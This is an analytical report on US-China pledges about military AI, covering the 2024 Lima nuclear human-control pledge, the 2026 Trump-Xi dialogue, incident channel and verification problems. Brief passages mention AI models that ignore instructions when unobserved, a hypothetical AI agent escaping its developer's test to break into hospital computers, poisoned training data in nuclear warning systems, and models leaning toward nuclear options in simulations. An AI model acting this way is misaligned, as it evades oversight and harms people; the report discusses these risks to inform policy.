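# US-China pledges on military AI: human control, limits on AI in biology and chemistry, and the problem of verification

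## Background: kinds of pledge, degrees of human control, and verification

Since 2024 the United States and China have made a few pledges on military artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2024 each government published a statement that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, but no written statement from their meeting contains that promise. Neither government has published a bilateral agreement that limits AI in biological or chemical weapons work.

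Six meetings make up the record:

- November 2023, Woodside, near San Francisco: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to start an official dialogue on AI.
- May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first round of that dialogue.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
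- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi set up the dialogue and agree on a channel for incidents.
- November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans must take part in major military decisions.

Fudan University, in Shanghai, traces the official talks back to the 2023 summit. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that observers did not believe the first round, in Geneva, had touched on nuclear decisions. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counted Geneva as the last official AI dialogue before Trump's visit to Beijing two years later.

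### From a remark to a treaty

How strongly these pledges bind governments depends a good deal on their form. Governments can use the same wording in an official's remark, separate summaries of a meeting, a joint statement, a political commitment or a treaty, and each form is more binding than the one before.

Trump and Bessent have both described understandings with China on AI, but only in remarks to the press, which bind nobody. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would look like, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding to CNBC the same day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve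 humans, Bessent says* quotes him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese government has not endorsed Bessent's wording, and he could phrase it differently later.

A spoken remark is still evidence, and sometimes good evidence. Neither The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) mentioned AI after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Those two documents alone would suggest that the leaders had agreed nothing on it. But Bessent had spoken of a planned dialogue, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it at a briefing the following week. By September both sides had put it in writing.

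Each side published its own account of what they had agreed, though. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting, which the other side has not signed. The White House fact sheet on the Washington summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents". These accounts differ only in vocabulary, but others differ in substance. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, pointed out that the White House listed rare earths among the results of the Beijing summit, while China's main diplomatic readout did not name them.

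The subject of a sentence in a readout helps show whether it claims an agreement. The White House readout of the Lima meeting said that "President Biden" raised concerns about cyberattacks and Taiwan, and that "the two leaders" affirmed the need for human control over nuclear use. The first statement records only what Biden told Xi, who may have disagreed or said nothing, while the second claims that both agreed. By that test, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting is weak support for Bessent's claim. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, which is a general proposal by Xi alone and does not mention military operations.

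A readout politically commits a government only to its own account of a meeting. When both readouts include the same point, both governments are politically committed to it. This happened at Lima, where the Chinese summary echoed the American sentence on nuclear weapons, and it is the main reason to give the Lima wording more weight than anything yet known about Shenzhen.

A joint statement has a single agreed text, so the parties can no longer dispute what they agreed to say. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but it does not mention AI. Its four points, published in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk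 talks*, found similar versions on all three governments' websites, differing mainly in the order of the names. Agreeing on the text did not make it binding. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. Governments may make one in a joint statement, but many joint statements contain no promises. The declaration's best-known line, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", expresses a shared belief that American and Soviet leaders had already put into a joint statement in November 1985. In the next line, the three countries promise that they "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. This promise is weak because it has no date. Political commitments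 can be much more substantial. Under the Vienna Document, last revised in 2011, states in Europe and North America share information about their armed forces. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop doing so, as noted in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026). No court could order Russia to resume. A state that breaks a political commitment loses other states' trust, but a state already at war with its neighbour may have little of that trust left.

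A treaty binds its parties under international law, even when governments change, until it expires or they withdraw under its terms. New START, the last treaty to cap US and Russian deployed strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China was never a party. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons already bind both the United States and China. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and holding biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans developing, producing, holding and using chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have.

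So any understanding on AI in biology and chemistry would start from existing law. On human control of military AI, the two countries' strongest pledge so far is a matching point in two separate readouts, which covers only nuclear weapons.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control over a weapon comes in degrees, which specialists describe by the person's place in the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, decides and acts.

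Suppose a drone on patrol finds a vehicle that its software identifies as an enemy missile launcher. With a human in the loop, the drone sends its pictures to an operator and cannot fire until the operator approves that strike. With a human on the loop, the drone begins the attack by itself while the operator watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, the drone selects and strikes the vehicle without anyone approving the strike or being able to stop it. The last human decision was to send the drone into the area.

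The arrangements are perhaps easiest to tell apart by what happens when the operator stays silent. If she is distracted or an enemy jams her radio, a drone with a human in the loop does not fire, while a drone with a human on the loop continues its attack unless its designers made it break off when it loses contact. If the whole attack lasts four seconds, she has little chance of stopping it even over a perfect link.

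It also matters which decision a human controls. A general who orders an operation is making a military decision, but every drone in that operation may still select and attack targets without human input.

An operator in the loop can approve every strike without making a real decision about any of them. She might have eight seconds to judge a target shown as a red box, the word "launcher" and a confidence score, with forty more boxes waiting. Or she might be under orders to approve whatever the software flags. The drone still cannot fire without her, so the design passes as human-in-the-loop, but the software has chosen the targets. Advocates of international rules on autonomous weapons added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude arrangements like this. Meaningful human control requires that a person have enough information, time and authority for approval to be a real decision.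 How much is enough remains in dispute. Neither the American readout from Lima nor Bessent's quoted remarks on Shenzhen include the word "meaningful".

This is a practical worry for both armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

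His point applies to much more than drones. Decision-support systems, software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who decides, can influence a decision even though they cannot fire a weapon. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, tended towards nuclear options in simulated crises. The magazine also describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A rule that a human must make the final decision would not, by itself, prevent such a report from reaching that person.

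### Limiting and informing

Arms control limits how many weapons a state may deploy, which kinds it may own, or what it may do with them. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Neither side gave up any missiles as part of the agreement. The United States used the hotline during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from miscalculating. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used it for a different purpose, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

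War on the Rocks classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 as confidence-building measures, on the grounds that they would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of AI power between them. That seems right. A promise to keep humans in charge of attacks is harder to classify. It rules out attacks that no person decided on, so its content resembles arms control, but it lacks the definitions and checks that arms control normally needs.

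The difference matters because a state can break a limit in secret and keep the advantage for years if nobody looks, whereas if it stops answering a hotline, the other side finds out on the next call. Information-sharing can also go wrong. A government may send false information, and the magazine warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. It still prefers them for AI at present because it sees little interest among the great powers in new arms control, and because AI has both peaceful and military uses, which makes cheating hard to detect and governments reluctant to disclose what they have.

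### The steps of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. The clearest example is verifying a cap on deployed missiles, such as the one in New START.

The parties first need a baseline. They agree on what counts as a missile and what counts as deployed, and each declares how many missiles it has and where. Without this baseline, an inspector who finds a missile in a shed can't tell whether it counts.

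The next step is monitoring. Each state watches the other with its national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence it can use without the other's cooperation. If the agreement allows, it also receives notifications and sends inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) provides for declarations and inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspection system.

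Governments then have to judge what the monitoring found, often on partial evidence. A satellite photograph may show one more launcher than an agreement allows, but the object could be a breach, a decoy or a vehicle due to be scrapped. Governments also have their own reasons to find a violation or overlook one. In deciding how much evidence to require before calling something a breach, they have to weigh the risk of false accusations against the risk of missing real cheating.

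The injured party can then do nothing, ask about the breach privately, demand an inspection, make its accusation public, suspend its own obligations or leave the agreement. Strictly speaking, verification is over by this point, but a state that expects no response to a breach has little reason to fear detection.

The human-control pledge has not reached the first of these steps. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two still have to settle the baseline questions of which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, even a complete recording of how one side launched an attack might not show whether that side had kept the pledge.

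## The 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons

### From Woodside to Lima

The idea behind the pledge was circulating in Washington well before Biden and Xi took it up. In April 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the recommendation.

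By November 2023, some of the press expected a much bigger pledge. Four days before the Woodside summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents would ban AI from autonomous weapons such as drones and from the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, told readers of his China newsletter that he "would be shocked" by such a pledge. He had heard that the two sides might set up a working group on AI, where Beijing also wanted to complain about American technology controls. Asia Times summarized an article in Breaking Defense (2023), an American news site, as saying that neither country was likely to accept a ban that limited its armed forces' use of AI, and that a US president could not promise one without Congress.

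The doubters were right, because at Woodside the presidents agreed only that their governments should talk about the risks of AI and made no promise about nuclear weapons.

Just before those talks began in Geneva in May 2024, observers told the South China Morning Post (2024) that both governments would favour requiring human input in decision systems for autonomous weapons and nuclear warheads. But the meeting produced no joint statement or concrete result, and the delegations probably did not discuss nuclear decisions. According to Saalman, the Americans hoped to discuss how to manage competition responsibly, while the Chinese wanted to soften US limits on technology transfers and start joint research projects.

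China was also reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons with the United States. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that official nuclear talks had resumed briefly in November 2023 and then stalled, and that Washington had spent months pressing Beijing to drop its resistance. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

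Two months later, in Lima on 16 November, Xi accepted much the same principle. When a reporter asked what had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, replied that the two governments did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did, and that reporters would have to ask Beijing about its reasons (Sullivan 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*).

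Another reporter asked how imminent the danger was. Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either technology, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. He described the pledge as nuclear risk reduction, meaning efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control.

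### The American and Chinese wording

The White House readout and the English readout from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), use almost the same wording. Both refer to a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the leaders "affirmed" in the American version and "stressed" in the Chinese one. The word "maintain" implies that humans already have this control, so neither government was promising to change what it did.

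The Mandarin text, which Han and Yang published for Xinhua, is slightly more ambiguous. It can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision that humans control the weapons' use. This difference matters little because the official English version has the American meaning.

The two readouts differ more in the text around the sentence. The American readout records agreement on the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety. The Chinese readout mentions neither risks nor safety, but does mention international cooperation and promoting AI "for good and for all". Only the American readout records that the leaders stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The omission is odd because the phrase is more Chinese than American. In October 2023, China had urged all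 countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI in its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing probably had no objection to the idea, but only the American readout records it as a joint commitment.

Neither text defines "human control" or "decision", and neither identifies which human must be in control.

### Six steps to a nuclear launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state receives warning of an attack and orders or restrains its nuclear forces. The pledge applies to one moment in that process. Suppose that a satellite detects what may be missiles heading for its owner's territory. Six things have to happen before that country fires back:

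1. Sensors collect the signals. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines, and radars track whatever is climbing. AI could help distinguish a faint launch from reflected sunlight, or combine readings from several radars. The pledge does not limit this.
2. Officers assess the warning. They have to tell an attack from a test, a space launch or a fault. Software could estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. This is also outside the pledge, even if no officer checks the estimate before the leader sees it.
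3. Planners give the leader options. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, helps to choose targets. AI could rank the possible strikes, predict the enemy's response to each, or cut a long list down to three. The pledge allows all of it.
4. The leader decides. In the United States the president alone can authorise nuclear use, usually with advice from senior officers and officials. In China authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, which Xi chairs. Here the pledge does apply. Software may advise, but a person has to decide.
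5. Communications carry the order. Crews must receive it and be sure that it is real. A Chinese order would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, according to a report that Saalman cites. AI could route the message around damaged links or flag a forgery. That is compatible with the pledge as long as the software only passes on orders and cannot create them.
6. Crews launch the missiles, which fly to their targets. AI could steer a missile past defences. Read literally, the pledge would even let software replace the crew, because a person has already made the decision.

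A government could therefore automate five of these steps and still claim to have kept its word.

The gap matters most before the decision. Warning software could mistake a fault for two hundred incoming missiles, leaving the president perhaps ten minutes to respond. She might ask sensible questions, get confident answers that all come from the same faulty software, and order retaliation for an attack that never happened. Her country would still have kept the pledge, because a human controlled the decision throughout.

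*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) gives several reasons why such errors are plausible. Developers have little data for training or testing AI for nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations. An adversary could tamper with the training data, perhaps to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Faster software can also leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy, and people under pressure may trust its recommendations too readily (automation bias).

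AI might also improve the information leaders receive. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that it could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that when rivals distrust each other and have to guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. If they are right, a ban on AI in warning systems could make a mistaken launch more likely. This can't be settled in general, because it depends on how well a particular system works, and governments keep the relevant tests secret.

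The word "decision" is also ambiguous. In a crisis, a leader who feared being killed in a first strike might switch on a system that would retaliate automatically if it detected nuclear explosions on home soil. His government could say that a human had made the decision hours in advance, and the two readouts do not rule out that reading. It would be more natural to say that the machine made the decision, since it determined whether an attack had taken place.

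AI used outside nuclear command can also affect nuclear decisions. Chen and Zhu noted Chinese and Russian concern that the United States could use AI to find and track mobile missile launchers. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. The Lima pledge would not stop the United States or China from building such a tracking system.

### American policy and Chinese doctrine

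The United States had already promised more than this on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, commits the country to keeping a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least part of sensing, assessing warnings and preparing options. "Executing" covers sending the order and carrying it out. The main loophole is the word "critical", because officials could classify warning software as helpful but not critical.

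Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2024, a month before Lima, Biden prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures in a national security memorandum, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2025 a month after Lima. Section 1638 states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. It therefore addresses the execution of an order, which the Lima sentence leaves open. But it is a domestic statement of policy and creates no obligation to China.

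At Lima, the United States accepted a narrower commitment than the one it had applied to itself. The most likely reason is that China would not accept a broader one, although neither government has said so. China has published much less about its nuclear command system, and a promise about "informing" decisions would have led others to ask about that system.

China's best-known nuclear commitment is its policy of no first use, under which it says it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It repeated this in two official policy papers in 2025. The United States has no such policy. No first use restricts the circumstances in which a leader may order a nuclear strike, but it does not require that a person give the order, as the Lima pledge does.

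The two commitments become linked if China launches on warning. A country that retaliates only after a nuclear explosion can rely less on its sensors, because the explosion itself proves it was attacked. But China appears to be moving away from waiting. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 describes building capabilities in "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The Catalan newspaper Ara, reporting on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, describes a shift towards being able to fire as soon as China detects incoming missiles, before they hit. Specialists call this early-warning counterstrike. According to Defence Industry Europe, SIPRI also estimates that China has about 620 warheads and had loaded hundreds of missiles into three silo fields by January 2026. Silos cannot move, which makes it more tempting to fire their missiles before an attack destroys them.

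An early-warning counterstrike launched on a false alarm would be a first strike. A Chinese leader who personally ordered one, believing it to be retaliation, would keep the Lima pledge on human control but break China's no-first-use policy. The United States runs the same risk of acting on a false alarm, because it has long kept the option of launching before incoming missiles land.

### Evidence of AI in both nuclear systems

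The clearest official evidence comes from General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to adopt it in the architecture of nuclear systems, said that it would remain subordinate to human authority, and repeated the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. His remarks are good evidence of what the command intended, but not of how much AI it had already installed.

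According to Saalman's survey, the US Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists possible uses of AI in radio receivers and terminals, and in the voice-conferencing system that serves the president and other national leaders. B-52 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, also appear to use AI in maintenance and communications. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on Trident missiles. The guidance system of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, does not learn or adapt as an AI system would.

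She found Chinese work that could feed directly into warning. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight. In 2015 the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work on software that recognises targets by combining data from several radars. AI could also improve the precision of the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, although there is little evidence that it already does. Discussions of AI in China do not feature the country's submarine-launched missiles.

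Saalman relied on technical, media and industry reports because official information is scarce, and in many entries she writes only that a system "may" or "could" use AI. This evidence does not establish that either country's nuclear warning depends on AI today, but the trend towards greater use is fairly clear. Yuan (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, notes that the People's Liberation Army has set 2035 as a milestone for modernisation, with AI integration as one of the main pillars. Most of the uses Saalman describes are in sensing, warning, communications and maintenance, where the Lima pledge does not apply.

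### The UN vote of 2025

A year after Lima, the UN General Assembly considered a broader rule. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It therefore covers the sensors and software that support a decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as the decision itself. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming human control. The resolution is not legally binding.

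*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly voted 118 to 9 in favour, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

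According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar, but it abstained. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up.

Britain and France voted against this resolution despite having promised human control in 2022, so a no vote did not necessarily mean opposition to human control. The American vote also reflected a wider hostility to UN rules on AI. The same autumn, the United States opposed a general resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024, and told the committee that the text risked leading towards "a global governance regime". Even so, the voting shows the limits of the Lima principle. The United States and China could both accept human control of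 the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither would vote for human control of the whole system that leads up to it.

### A free promise or a first norm?

Sullivan's own remarks support the argument that the two leaders gave up nothing by making the pledge. If nobody was about to give AI the launch decision, they renounced something neither wanted. They kept every use of AI that their armed forces were pursuing. A leader also has a selfish reason to keep the promise, since a machine that can launch nuclear weapons takes away his power to refuse a launch.

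The pledge had no military downside for China, but it seems to have had a diplomatic one, which would explain why Beijing didn't endorse the same words earlier, in Seoul. China may have disliked the forum more than the principle, because it has generally stayed out of Western-led efforts to set rules for military AI. Or it may have seen any joint statement on nuclear weapons as a concession to Washington.

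Supporters of the pledge stress that it was a first. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made such a statement before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, found that the nuclear sentence was the notable new element in a White House readout that otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside. Although the pledge requires no concessions today, it may also constrain later decisions. If faster missiles leave a leader only a few minutes to respond, some officers may argue for automatic retaliation, and their opponents could cite the pledge made in Lima.

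There is some sign that the pledge is already being used this way. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times in September 2026, describes how American and Chinese experts built on the 2024 principle by proposing ways to protect nuclear command from AI-run cyberattacks. Saalman counts Lima as an advance because earlier Chinese statements had referred only to human control of "relevant weapon systems", without saying which. She also points out that China's November 2025 white paper returned to this vaguer phrase. The phrase could include nuclear weapons, so Beijing has not withdrawn the pledge, but it passed up an easy chance to repeat it.

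SIPRI (2025) counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having explicitly said that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Lima pledge seems to set a real but very narrow norm. It makes a future move to automated launch harder to justify, but does little about the more immediate danger that a leader will act on bad information from a machine.

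The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed the Lima sentence. Sullivan said at the time that he had received no assurances from the incoming team. Cotton's testimony, two months into Trump's second term, was consistent with the pledge, but he was restating American policy, not a commitment to China. The administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, which leaves the status of the 2022 wording uncertain, although Saalman found in February 2026 that nobody had explicitly overturned it. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen would presumably cover a nuclear strike as a "major" military operation, but his remarks quoted in The Straits Times do not mention nuclear weapons.

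## The 2026 Trump-Xi understandings on military AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. On AI, they agreed in writing only to talk and to warn each other of incidents. The promise about military operations came last, and its only source is a television interview Bessent gave after the Shenzhen meeting.

### Beijing, May

Both governments left AI out of their written summaries of the Beijing summit. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dealt mainly with trade, including purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm products.

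The agreement to hold a dialogue became official on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun answered a question about it at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. According to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, he said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments. He added that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. The published summary of his answer does not mention weapons or armed forces.

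Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pointed out that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point. Beijing was willing to announce it first in May, which makes its silence after Shenzhen more noticeable.

DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford University, described the promise of the new channels as "uncertain". This caution was reasonable because the two governments had so far agreed only to talk.

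### Washington, September

Officials prepared the next step during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, reported that the two teams discussed AI in consultations on the economy and trade. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent had focused on creating the incident channel. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China and says he met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue. Both men mainly handle economic policy, which may help explain why the written results contain so little about armed forces.

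The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. As Berkowitz quotes it, the new dialogue will cover "risks and benefits related to SI" and hold its next meeting by November. China's one-page readout gave little detail but contained the same elements, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In it, China promised a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and set the dialogue for November. Since the two accounts match, both governments are politically committed to the dialogue and the communication channel.

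The two sides do not quite agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that the leaders had decided to call it "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November Trump told reporters that Xi likes the term. But on 28 September Guo still called the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

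The choice of name could affect what a future agreement covers. The Trump administration uses SI for all AI, including fairly simple software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in an essay quoted by VOA, describing something "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If a future agreement restricted "SI" without defining it, a government could argue that its drones were not covered because their software was not superintelligent.

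Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent said the talks could cover protocols for responding to critical threats. His examples were AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The two governments share these dangers. His examples did not include the more sensitive subject of how their armed forces use AI against each other.

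Guo presented the dialogue as a path towards global governance of AI, in which China wants the United Nations to play a central role. Trump wanted much less, saying in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he hoped to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel is the most practical result of the three summits, but neither government has explained when it would use it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but AI incidents may be harder to recognise than missile launches, since a Cold War leader could usually tell whether his own side had fired. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and started breaking into hospital computers in Shanghai, the company might need days to discover that the agent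 was its own, and Washington could not warn Beijing until the company told it. If the agent came from a military laboratory, a warning would also reveal a secret programme.

In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If faulty software steered a Chinese naval drone into an American ship, officials might use the AI channel, the military one or both. Agreeing in advance which to use would save time when each side would want to know quickly whether the collision was deliberate.

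Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think-tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair description of the aim. In September the two governments created forums to discuss AI but did not agree to limit what either could do with it.

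### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose, speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from common dangers and to avert any "misunderstanding between our two systems".

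Bessent confirmed the plan for an incident channel. He said, more tentatively, that he expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before companies release them and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

Such an exchange could be useful without being very intrusive. Before releasing a new model, a company can test whether it helps users plan a cyberattack, for example, or ignores instructions when it appears to be unobserved. A badly designed test can miss a dangerous ability, so engineers in one country could learn from how engineers in the other design their tests. They would not have to share their results or give anyone access to a model.

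Such an exchange would have little direct effect on weapons, however, because armed forces don't release their targeting software the way companies release models to customers. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is broader and could cover military systems, but "best practices" are advice that a government can ignore.

The speech still makes it more believable that human control came up in Shenzhen, because it shows that Bessent was already thinking about the subject before he left for China.

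### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour and continued talking over lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also discussed trade and Taiwan, so they are unlikely to have examined military AI in much detail.

China's official account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the government posted on its website. It attributes the call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" to Xi and does not record it as something both leaders agreed. The account does record agreement elsewhere, using the words "the two sides agreed" for a decision to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

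Other reports of the meeting suggest that both leaders wanted to cooperate more on AI. The Bloomberg report *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in the Straits Times, interprets the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to do so. The Bulgarian news report *Не подкрепям „независимостта на Тайван“, САЩ са силни, Китай също е силен*, from 24 Chasa, says Trump told Xi they should expand cooperation on farm products, energy and AI. Neither report mentions a promise about weapons.

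The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg wrote its report, and VOA later did not find the military pledge in any written statement.

Over those two days, Trump spoke publicly both against and in favour of regulating AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions on 19 November. VOA quotes Trump in Shenzhen as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good". But *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

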